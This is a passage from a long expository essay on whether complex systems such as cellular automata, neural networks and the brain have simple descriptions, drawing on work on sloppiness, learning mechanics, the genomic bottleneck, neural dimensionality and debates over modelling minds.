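Whether a parameter matters depends on what people measure. Machta and colleagues found no sloppiness in a seven-parameter version of the hopping particles after a single step, because each parameter then has its own visible effect. The hierarchy appeared only over several steps. Biologists who measured every reaction in the cell separately wouldn't expect a hierarchy either. A sloppy model's predictions are reliable only if they depend on the same stiff combinations as the data, and a mutation or a drug may alter a part that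 the data left undetermined. Even so, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, note that sloppy models often predict responses to drug regimens very different from those used to fit them.

The eigenvalues also have a technical weakness, because they change if a rate is measured in kilohertz instead of hertz. Transtrum and colleagues therefore also measure how far the predictions can move when a combination of parameters goes from one extreme to the other. These distances, called widths, don't depend on units, and they show the same steady decline as the eigenvalues.

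They also suggest that sloppiness is why the world is comprehensible. This is harder to assess because, as they acknowledge, scientists may choose subjects in which they can see patterns. If a cell circuit had hundreds of parameters that all mattered separately, few people would try to model it, and it would not appear in a collection of successful models.

### Short rules with complicated results

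A system can also be simple in its rule and complicated in everything the rule produces. Cellular automata are the standard example. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, together with a rule for computing the next row from the present one. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives the formula for one of them, Rule 30, which amounts to

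new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

In words, if a cell or its right-hand neighbour is 1, the cell's new value is the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's value. Otherwise it copies its left-hand neighbour. Starting from a single 1, the first five steps are:

```
step 0   0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0
step 1   0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0
step 2   0 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0
step 3   0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0
step 4   0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0
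step 5   1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

At step 2, for example, the middle cell becomes 0 because it and the cell to its left were both 1. The middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and as it continues it looks like a record of coin tosses. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram offered prizes for settling whether it is random in various senses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that the column doesn't start repeating in the first billion steps, and asks for a proof that it never will. According to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*, another of the three questions is whether finding the nth cell always takes work that grows at least in proportion to n. If it does, there is no real shortcut, and finding the billionth cell takes work comparable to running the rule a billion times.

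Some equally simple-looking rules do have shortcuts. Under Rule 90, a new cell is 1 if its left and right neighbours differ. Starting from a single 1, you can work out any cell of the millionth row from the binary digits of its row number and position, without computing the rows in between. No one has found such a method for Rule 30. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) contains a proof that the middle column can't settle down to a single value, but leaves open whether it could eventually repeat a longer cycle. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some shortcuts that need little memory. A machine that reads the binary digits of n from last to first, with no memory except its internal state, would need at least 8,191 states to output the column's nth cell. For Rule 90's middle column, which is a 1 followed by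 zeros for ever, two states are enough. Neither result establishes how much computation Rule 30 requires, so its lack of a shortcut remains a well-supported guess.

For some simple systems, there is a proof that no formula can predict every outcome. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* records that Alex Smith proved that a machine with just two states and three symbols is universal, meaning that it can run any program if its tape is suitably prepared. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. No formula can therefore predict the outcome of every computation on a universal machine, however short its table, though particular computations may still be easy to predict.

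Even a compact rule that covers many steps of a system at once may not answer the question people care about. A Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), describes an AI system based on Google's language model Gemini that found such rules for 11 six-state Turing machines and proved them correct. Nobody knows whether any of these machines ever stops, even with the rules.

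Rule 30 also shows that a pattern can be simple by one of the measures discussed earlier and complex by another. Its billionth row, like the digits of π, has low Kolmogorov complexity, but it takes a great deal of computation to produce. A person who saw only that row would be very unlikely to guess the rule.

### Neural networks as a test case

Artificial neural networks are a good place to test these ideas because everything in them can be observed. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* notes that physicists usually found approximate laws before the underlying ones, whereas anyone who trains a network already knows the exact rule that changes its weights.

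Lillicrap and Kording contrasted a network's short training code with its millions of learned weights. Rule 30 also produces complexity from a short rule, but it takes in nothing after its first row, while a network gets most of its complexity from its training data. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters. Even the compressed versions were not readable. Lillicrap and Kording expect systems with broader abilities to compress less well, since someone who can recognise objects and also play Go needs the knowledge for both.

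They also reject the comparison with a gas. Gas atoms are interchangeable and have short memories, but each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that in effect goes back to the animal's birth. The weights of a trained network are similar to brain cells in this way, because they depend on everything that happened during training. Shuffling them would stop the network from working, whereas shuffling the molecules in a tin of air would not change the pressure.

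This is a strong argument against a short formula that could do the network's job, but a weaker one against short formulas for particular quantities. The gas law can't replace the gas either, but it is useful because people often want to know only the pressure. A trained network might likewise have overall properties that follow simple laws, even if its detailed knowledge does not.

Research on sloppiness provides some evidence of this kind. Mao and colleagues discuss experiments that trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The networks had between 0.6 million and 50 million weights and differed in architecture and training method. The researchers recorded each network's predictions throughout training and measured how far apart any two sets of predictions were. The predictions of very different networks changed in similar ways during training. Fifty dimensions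 accounted for 98% of the structure in the distances, and two accounted for 71%.

Large networks can fit even random labels, so a lack of flexibility doesn't explain this pattern. Mao and colleagues attribute it to the task, particularly because a few broad features of natural images account for most of their variation. They support this with an exact analysis of linear models, which they found follow similar routes. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) also supports this explanation. Its network learned to fit scrambled labels perfectly, but the number of influential parameter combinations grew during training. The simplicity seems to come largely from the data, so it may not carry over to a task with less regular data. The fifty dimensions also describe only how predictions differ between networks and stages of training, not how any one network reaches its predictions.

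### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a theory of how neural networks learn is already emerging, and proposes calling it "learning mechanics". The theory would use simple laws to predict overall properties of training, much as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

They offer five lines of evidence:

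- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks without nonlinear steps, for instance, learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and realistic networks often behave similarly.
- Very large networks become simpler in the limit of infinite size, as gases do. Theorists have found two limits of infinite width. In the "lazy" limit a network's internal features barely change during training, and in the "rich" limit they adapt to the data.
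- Some overall quantities follow simple empirical laws, including the scaling laws for a model's error.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings. With the right scaling, engineers can tune the learning rate (the size of each training step) on a small network and use the same value on a much larger one.
- Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

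The last of these is the closest to universality in physics, but it is less well established. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that how similar two networks' internal representations look depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

Their best example of a quantitative law concerns the "sharpness" of the loss, which is the network's error as a function of its weights. Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Consider one weight, w, with a loss of

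L(w) = ½ s w²

where s is the sharpness. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weight against the slope, s × w, by an amount set by the learning rate, η. Each step therefore replaces w with (1 − ηs)w. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, the weight goes 1, −0.5, 0.25 and settles at the bottom of the valley. If s is 25, it goes 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.4 and flies off. The boundary lies at s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

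In 2021 Jeremy Cohen, one of the paper's co-authors, and others found that training usually reaches the boundary and stays near it without failing. In three architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there while the loss kept falling. A lower learning rate gave a higher plateau, as the formula implies. The law has no free parameters, since the experimenter chooses η, and it holds for networks whose individual weights nobody can predict.

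Later work explained why the weights don't diverge. Unlike a perfect parabola, a real loss has a curvature that depends on other weights. If another weight, u, controls the sharpness, the loss is ½ s(u) w², and its slope in the direction of u is ½ s′(u) w². Gradient descent therefore moves u towards lower sharpness, and pushes harder as the swings in w grow. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the swings shrink and the sharpness can rise again. Researchers have not yet explained why sharpness tends to rise in realistic networks. The experiments computed every step from the whole training set, whereas engineers normally use small random batches, for which the theory is less complete.

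Simon and colleagues want much more than a collection of such results. They want learning mechanics to start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experiments confirm, and cover training, internal representations and final weights together. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers and explicit about where it fails. They don't expect it to describe everything, because a theory as detailed as the thing it describes would be of little use. They accept that existing work falls well short of these demands. For example, no theory can reliably predict the exponents in scaling laws before someone measures them.

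They also reply to people who think the project is hopeless because decades of effort have produced no theory. They say that successful deep learning is recent, that far more researchers now work on it, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Others object that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. They agree that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but say that partial theories already help with choices such as the learning rate. When critics say that the field really needs a theory of data, they reply that both are necessary, which fits the evidence from sloppiness. They doubt that AI will suddenly solve the problem alone, and add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

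*Quick paper review*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the theory so far explains phenomena that experimenters had already found. The main exception, according to the review, is the rules for scaling the training settings, which engineers could have found by trial or with toy models. The edge of stability is a fairly good example of the reviewer's complaint, since researchers discovered the plateau before they explained it. The reviewer finds the reply about AI the weakest, largely because it relies on present theory being useful.

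The reviewer also objects that even complete success would leave much of deep learning unexplained, because learning mechanics isn't meant to reveal the algorithms that any particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues don't really dispute this. They compare their project to physics and leave the inner workings of trained networks to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology.

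## Whether the brain has a simple description

People who think the brain has a simple description argue for it indirectly, because nobody has the brain's equivalent of a neural network's learning code. They cite the small size of the genome, the repetitive look of the cortex, the evolution of clever animals, and recordings in which many neurons seem to follow a few shared patterns.

### The genome is too small to list the wiring

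The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The brain has around 85 billion neurons and some 100 trillion (10^14) synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. A list of the wiring would have to name the target of every synapse, and it takes about 36 bits to pick one neuron out of 85 billion. The list would therefore need

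10^14 × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10^15 bits

which is 450 terabytes, or about 580,000 times the size of the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, did the same sum with rounder numbers. He put the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, though his figures give about 600,000. He also noted that recording the strength of each synapse would add a few more bits apiece.

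So the genome can't contain a list of the brain's connections, and must instead contain rules for growing them. In some smaller animals, a list would fit. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with a yes or no for every pair of them takes about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

That much is hardly disputed, but the argument for a simple description also requires that rules small enough to fit in the genome must make the brain fairly simple. In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers began a public quarrel over this claim. According to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, a repost of Myers's first attack, Kurzweil estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes, with about half of that for the brain, which he equated with a million lines of code. Myers called the premise "utterly false".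 He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools with some conditional logic, and said that the brain develops through interactions between cells, of which biologists understand only a tiny fraction.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome, only to show that the design was less complex than some theorists had supposed and would not take trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that the genome is a seed, and that later activities and interactions add more and more information to it. The NESS (2010) pointed out that the two men agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. They disagreed about how much the genome's size reveals about the brain's complexity.

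Kolmogorov complexity settles part of this. For any particular brain,

K(brain) ≤ G + S + R + E + c

Here G is the length of the genome, S is the information in the starting conditions (such as the state of the fertilised egg), R is a record of the chance events during development, E is a record of the person's experience, and c is the length of a program that simulates how cells grow and interact. The interactions between cells have no separate term because the result of a process that follows fixed rules has a short description, however intricate it looks, as Rule 30 shows. Kurzweil was therefore right that development does not add information just by being complicated.

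Myers was right that some of the information comes from outside the genome. Identical twins have almost the same genome but differently wired brains. In an adult, E may be far larger than G, since people have to learn facts such as that clowns carry balloons. Chance matters less if the aim is to describe a recipe for a working brain rather than one particular brain, because a recipe can include a rule such as "connect to about 10% of nearby neurons" and leave the choice of neurons to chance. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) treats such randomness as useful because it makes individuals differ.

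Kurzweil's estimate also leaves out c, the length of the interpreter. His million lines of code would run only on a machine that already behaves like a living cell, with all its chemistry. The laws of physics may have a short description, so c might not be enormous, but simulating a growing brain from those laws would take more computation than anyone could supply.

Genome length is a loose guide to how complicated a brain is. Zador mentions that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, and its brain is presumably not 40 times as complicated. He concludes that, since genomes can grow, the human genome may have stayed small because a tight limit favours general rules over very specific ones.

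Even if we accept the genome as an upper limit, a 775-megabyte description is not simple. Printed at 3,000 letters a page, the genome would fill about a million pages. Kurzweil's million lines of code would be 5,000 times as long as Karpathy's 200-line language model. The genome also contains some specific skills. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Cosmides and Tooby would expect the genome to contain a great many such skills.

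### Growing a network from a small genome

A short rule can wire a huge network. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, but a grid can't do much. Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) asked in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* whether short rules can specify a network that is good at something before it has learned anything.

They used two artificial networks. The larger one corresponds to the brain and performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one corresponds to the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of zeros and ones, loosely like the molecular tags on a real cell. The small network takes in the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole large network.

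The researchers briefly trained the large network on its task, fitted the small network to the resulting weights, used the small network to generate a new large one, and repeated the cycle. For the digits, they did this 500 times. They then tested the large network generated by the small one, without further training.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score of an ordinary trained network |
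|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | About 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | About 3,500-fold | Close to the trained score | – |

Guessing would score 10% on either the digits or the photographs. When the researchers shuffled the digit network's weights, its score fell to that level, so the small network had captured how the weights were arranged and not just their typical sizes.

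These results show that the genomic bottleneck (the team's name for the mismatch between genome and brain) need not prevent useful innate abilities. They don't show that this compression works at the scale of a human brain. The best compression was about 3,500-fold, while a full human wiring list would need 580,000-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the minimum size of the small network grows only logarithmically with the number of neurons, which suggests that much greater compression is possible in principle.

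The compressed networks were also less general than the team had hoped. They started with a higher score but learned no faster than ordinary networks. A small network fitted to digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes. Shuvaev and colleagues got better results when they moved from photographs to house numbers. Networks grown from the compressed version did as well as networks that inherited all the weights, and when the team passed on only the first layer, the compressed version learned faster. A simulated cheetah grown from a network compressed 4.9-fold ran normally, whereas cheetahs that learned from scratch often tumbled along on their heads.

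Unlike evolution, the procedure passes what each large network has learned back into the small one. A real animal can't write its experience into its genes. Shuvaev and colleagues consider the overall effect similar to Darwinian evolution, but the experiment shows only that compact rules exist for these tasks. It doesn't show that natural selection would find them. The rules are also hard to understand, because the small digit network consists of 1,973 numbers, and reading them all wouldn't explain how it works.

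### One circuit, many copies

A more ambitious argument concerns the cortex, the brain's wrinkled outer layer, which is critical for memory, perception and deliberate action. Supporters of this argument hold that the cortex consists of many copies of one small circuit, that every copy learns by the same rule, and that areas differ mainly because they receive different inputs. If so, describing the circuit and its learning rule would describe much of the cortex.

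Repetition would make the description much shorter. Suppose the circuit has 10,000 neurons, each with 1,000 connections inside the circuit (round figures for illustration). Naming one neuron out of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, so the wiring of one copy needs about 133 million bits, or 17 megabytes. The same 17 megabytes would describe the wiring inside all 1.6 million copies in a cortex of 16 billion neurons.

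Zador says neuroscientists have long speculated about such a "canonical" circuit, and he cites the similar wiring of the visual and auditory cortex as evidence. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use it to see. These results are hard to explain if the auditory cortex is built only for hearing.

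However, the rewired cortex's map of line angles was less orderly than a normal one, and the animals' vision was less sharp. Zador also accepts that each area has its idiosyncrasies. The 17 megabytes cover only connections within a circuit. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that growing nerve fibres find their way by chemical gradients left over from the family tree of dividing cells, but it notes that the brain's many long-range pathways need more elaborate codes than local branching does.

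*The Brain Abstracted*, by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2024), lists many more differences that a single-circuit account would have to explain or ignore. The cortex has an estimated 180 distinct regions in each hemisphere. The retina alone may have 100 to 150 types of neuron. Researchers expected a synapse to need only a handful of kinds of protein, but found 2,000 to 3,000. The cortex holds only about 19% of the brain's neurons, and most of the others are in the cerebellum. Neuroscientists used to attribute learning in the cerebellum to one process, the long-term weakening of synapses, but experiments have since found a surprising variety of learning rules there.

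Some of this variety may not matter. Two computers with different chips can run the same program, and two synapses with different proteins might follow the same rule. But the cerebellum's wiring looks very regular, and the single learning rule that seemed to fit it turned out not to be enough. If the same were true of the cortex, the argument could still rely on a repeated circuit, but not on a single rule.

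### What evolution found easy

Salamon and colleagues looked for evidence in the evolution of animals. They reasoned that if intelligence depends on a few principles, evolution should be able to produce a more intelligent animal by adding more copies of existing brain structures, much as engineers build a faster parallel computer by adding circuits. Extra copies should help little if intelligence is instead a collection of unrelated tricks. They compared such a collection to the Manhattan phone book, in which no simple edit to the first half would produce the numbers in the second.

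They then cited studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats, and across species. Zador's account of human evolution fits these findings. He puts the origin of modern humans at a few hundred thousand years ago, which leaves little time for a long series of new mechanisms to evolve. He also knows of no evidence that our brains use any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

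The link between brain size and intelligence is weak, though. The 2005 meta-analysis by Michael McDaniel that Salamon and colleagues cite found a correlation of about 0.33 in humans, so brain size accounts for roughly a ninth of the variation in test scores. Size is also an imperfect guide across species, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. And the correlation fits the Swiss army knife view too, because a larger brain has room for more tricks as well as for more copies of one circuit.

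Convergent evolution is better evidence. Complex learning arose separately in cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives), crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses resembled a flatworm, so complex learning seems to have evolved more than once from something like a flatworm. Salamon and colleagues infer that complex learning evolves relatively easily once an animal has a nervous system. Evolving a nervous system may have been much harder. They mention an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that the first nervous systems might have needed an extremely unlikely coincidence. We would not notice how unlikely it was, because creatures who can ask the question exist only where it happened.

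It is also unclear whether something easy to evolve must have a short description. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, though an eye has many specialised parts. Their convergence shows that good eyesight is useful and that small improvements lead towards it.

The evidence from crows is hard to combine with the argument from the uniform cortex. Birds have no layered cortex like ours, and octopus brains are organized completely differently. If these animals share a principle of learning with us, it must be more abstract than the cortical circuit, and a description of that circuit would include a lot of detail that intelligence doesn't need.

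Salamon and colleagues also report some evidence on the other side. People are excellent at evolutionarily old tasks, such as seeing and finding their way, and poor at new ones, such as doing long sums in their heads. They often manage the new tasks by using an old ability, for instance by picturing an abstract idea. This suggests that evolution produces specific abilities more easily than general ones, but also that a collection of specific abilities can approximate general intelligence fairly well. Cosmides and Tooby's later account of improvisational intelligence is similar.

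### How many dimensions brain activity has

Recordings of living brains offer a more direct test. Suppose someone records 100 neurons at once. Their firing rates at any moment define a point in a space of 100 dimensions, and the point moves as the activity changes. If the rates all rise and fall together, the point moves along a line and one number gives its position, so the activity has one dimension, however many neurons there are.

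Real activity is rarely so neat, so researchers use measures such as the participation ratio:

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction in the space. If ten directions have equal variation, D is 10. If one direction has 90% of the variation and nine others share the rest equally, D is about 1.2.

For years, researchers could usually describe the activity they recorded with far fewer dimensions than there were neurons. Describing the activity of a hundred neurons in the motor cortex of a reaching monkey might take only ten or so dimensions. This encouraged the idea that brain activity is simple underneath and that a model with a few variables could describe it. Such a model would be a successful case of coarse-graining.

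Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, offered a less exciting explanation. Neural activity tends to change smoothly as the task changes, so a simple task limits how many dimensions it can have. The limit is roughly

(L₁/ℓ₁) × (L₂/ℓ₂) × …

with one bracket for each feature of the task that varies. L is the range of that feature, and ℓ is how far it can change before the activity looks substantially different. Suppose a monkey reaches in any direction around a circle, each reach takes 600 milliseconds, and the activity stays similar over about 90 degrees and 100 milliseconds. The limit is then (360/90) × (600/100) = 24 dimensions. It would still be about 24 if the researchers recorded a million neurons.

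A recording with 20 dimensions in this experiment would therefore reflect the reaching task more than the brain. If the recording had only three, the task could not explain the low number, and the simplicity would have to come from the brain's own circuits. Researchers therefore need to compare a low number with the limit for the task before treating it as a discovery about the brain.

A richer task can raise the limit. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed mice 2,800 natural images and recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex. They showed each image twice and kept only the variation that both showings shared, since random noise would otherwise look like extra dimensions. The variation shrank slowly from one dimension to the next, and the nth dimension had about 1/n as much as the first. If that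 pattern held exactly over 2,800 dimensions, the first ten would cover only 34% of the variation and the first hundred 61%.

They also had an explanation for the 1/n. If the variation shrank any more slowly, the code would stop being smooth, and a tiny change to an image could alter the response drastically. For images that vary in d ways, smoothness requires the variation to fall faster than

1/n^(1 + 2/d)

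For natural images d is very large, so the exponent can be close to 1. For striped patterns that differ only in their angle, d is 1 and the exponent has to be above 3. When the team showed the mice simpler sets of images, the variation fell more steeply, as one would also expect from Gao and Ganguli's argument. The visual cortex seems to use nearly as many dimensions as a smooth code allows.

For *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons* (2024), Manley, Lu and colleagues recorded far more cells, across much of the mouse cortex. The number of reliable dimensions kept growing as they included more neurons, with no sign of levelling off. Half of the variation lay in 16 dimensions, which correlated with the mouse's behaviour. The other dimensions had no obvious connection with its behaviour or with anything it was sensing.

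A model with 16 variables could thus describe much of what happens in a mouse's cortex and still miss half of it. Nobody knows how much the missing half matters. It might include memories, plans or preparation for things the experiment did not require, or it might be a by-product with no function.

These findings are strong evidence against a short summary of the cortex's activity, but not against a short learning rule, since such a rule can produce high-dimensional activity from rich data. The 1/n law, like the gas law, is itself a simple description of one overall property of that activity.

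### Simplicity made in the laboratory

Chirimuuta draws a broader lesson from cases like the reaching monkey. Brains have an enormous number of parts, no two quite alike, and they keep changing. Neuroscientists get stable and simple results by holding conditions fixed, breeding standardized animals, and leaving things out of their models. She concludes that the simple patterns are partly products of the research, so nobody should assume that the brain contains them outside experiments. She calls this view "haptic realism", after the sense of touch. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, Chirimuuta argues that scientists learn about real things by handling and reshaping them for practical ends, and can't separate out their own contribution afterwards.

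Her main historical example is reflex theory, which dominated the study of the nervous system in the early twentieth century. In a reflex, a signal travels from a sense organ to the spinal cord or brain and then to a muscle, as when the eyelid closes because an object is approaching. The physiologists Jacques Loeb and Ivan Pavlov treated reflexes as the elements from which all behaviour is built. Pavlov added conditioned reflexes, in which a dog learns to salivate at the ticking of a metronome because food has followed it before. In 1929 the psychologists Hull and Baernstein reported that a growing number of researchers took the conditioned reflex to be the basic mechanism of all mental life.

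Chirimuuta (2021) recounts in *Reflex theory, cautionary tale* that simple reflexes, the supposed elements of behaviour, were not constant. The knee jerk changes with posture and attention. The area of skin where stimulation makes a dog scratch varies from day to day. Pavlov found that footsteps, street cries and passing shadows spoiled his results, so he had a laboratory built to keep them out. Even there, two of his dogs fell into a kind of trance after many sessions and stopped responding as the theory required. When an expected reflex failed to appear, theorists attributed the failure to "inhibition", often without independent evidence of it. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein concluded that the simple reflex was a product of the experiments.

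Some reflex theorists did not mind. Charles Sherrington, who did as much as anyone to establish the theory, called the simple reflex "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction". The psychologist B. F. Skinner defined a reflex simply as an observed correlation between stimulus and response, and cared mainly about controlling behaviour. Chirimuuta thinks this version escapes most of the criticisms but failed by its own standard, which was control. When Keller and Marian Breland, two of Skinner's former assistants, tried to mass-produce commercial shows of trained animals outside the laboratory, the animals' instincts kept interrupting what they had learned.

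Chirimuuta does not think that neuroscience in general has failed in this way. In her own precis of *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta imagines a physics that had studied only falling objects in a vacuum, and so had nothing to tell people who watch things float and glide. She presents that as the worst case for philosophers who rely on neuroscience, and says that the real situation is less drastic. (The neuroscientist Romain Brette is more dismissive. Brette's *The brain in theory* concludes that ideas such as computation, information and prediction are poorly suited to the study of living brains.)

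Reviewers have mostly praised the book but resisted its conclusions about realism. Haueis reports in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted* that the philosopher Zoe Drayson replied that a realist can accept very convoluted theories, as long as they give us knowledge of the world. She added that scientists who interfere with brains for practical reasons may still learn something true. Coelho Mollo, in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, argued that if an idea such as mental representation is as fruitful as Chirimuuta allows, we have reason to think it captures something real. Chirimuuta answered that she is a realist at heart and that she disagrees with people who expect the sciences to fit together neatly.

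Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta’s The Brain Abstracted*, objected that Chirimuuta's picture of neuroscience is itself too simple. She treats the search for mechanisms as a search for fixed parts, like reflexes. Burnston and others look for parts whose function changes with context, and this looser kind of decomposition would survive most of Goldstein's criticisms. Burnston also pointed out that Chirimuuta is inconsistent, because if every description of the brain depends on some simplifying framework, she can't say without qualification that the real brain could not be a computer.

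The history of reflex theory supports a narrower conclusion than the one she draws. The theory failed because its claims about behaviour outside the laboratory were wrong. Critics could see this by watching animals walk around, and the Brelands discovered it while training animals commercially. This is a good reason to test any simple model of the brain under conditions unlike those that produced it, but not to expect every such model to fail.

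The variety of the brain's parts also doesn't settle whether a short set of rules could have produced them. The genome argument shows that this variety must come from a limited set of inherited rules, together with chance and experience. Chirimuuta's evidence makes it likely that the rules are numerous and untidy, but we can't determine their length from it.

### Whether mathematics can model a mind

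Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), arguing that mathematics can't adequately model the brain at all, and that machines with general intelligence are therefore impossible. They accept that the brain is a physical system and don't believe in an immaterial soul. They argue that human intelligence is the product of a complex system, which exchanges energy with its surroundings, evolves, and has no fixed set of possible states. Such systems are non-ergodic. Machine learning works only if future data come from the same source as the training data, and non-ergodic systems don't provide that. They conclude that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence and that, since computers can only run models, no computer will have such intelligence.

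A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith take a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average over many players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often keeps only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their money every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If every player starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is in theory about £13,000, while the typical player has 52p.

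Although the gamble illustrates non-ergodicity well, it is a poor example of the limits of mathematics because it has an exact model that fits in one sentence. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is unusually regular and say that it doesn't generalise to real complex systems. In that case, non-ergodicity isn't what makes the brain hard to model, and the difficulty must come from the other properties on their list.

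Learning from data doesn't require ergodicity either. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it for ever. This is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads will be 90% or 10%, not the 50% average over all the coins. A learner who has seen other coins from the bag can't predict which kind will be drawn, but can soon infer it from the tosses and then predict them well. After three heads in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 that the coin favours heads.

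Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger point when they say that the world can change in ways that no past data covered. A low training error therefore doesn't guarantee good performance in the future. But a machine could still succeed without that guarantee. People don't have it either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond adequately to new situations without any preparation. If one physical system can do this, the two need to explain why no machine could.

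Their reason is that nobody can get the necessary model. Some of their opponents argue that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this would require the starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, as well as everything in the environment that affects them. This is a strong objection to any plan to copy a brain atom by atom, and it makes a complete predictive model of one person look hopeless.

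The conclusion about machines also depends on the premise that a machine can have general intelligence only if its builders first model the system that produces it in people. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligence must require the whole system, because even partial disturbances, such as intoxication, impair human thought. But this shows only that human thought depends on the human brain working properly. A bird can't fly with a damaged wing either, but that doesn't mean a flying machine has to copy the bird, since aeroplanes fly without feathers.

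Zador defends a milder form of the premise. He argues that people want an intelligent machine to have abilities close to human ones, so it will have to be built like a brain, just as an aeroplane can't dive into the water and catch a fish the way a bird can. The AI systems of the past few years are evidence against him. Their builders took a few ideas from neuroscience but had no model of the brain to work from. They wrote a fairly short training procedure and applied it to an enormous amount of human writing, so the match with human abilities came largely from the data.

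Landgrebe and Smith grant that language models are computable partial models, and that they are useful if someone checks their output carefully. They doubt that test scores show more than this. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a popular programming test that a strong model had often failed. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and signs that several companies' models had seen some of the answers in training. When a newer test built partly to avoid such leaks came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% on the old one, though Landgrebe and Smith note that the new test was also harder. They accept that bad tests don't prove their thesis.

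But leaked answers can't explain recent results in mathematics. AI systems now solve open problems, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and there were no solutions to copy. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of words and symbols absent from their training material, but a new proof of an open problem is such a sequence.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and proofs that a computer can check, while a conversation or a political crisis has neither. That is a real difference, and success in mathematics doesn't show that machines can handle every open-ended situation as well as people can. But they claim that no machine ever will, so they would have to show that only someone who already has a model of intelligence can build it.

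## Whether a general learner can be simple

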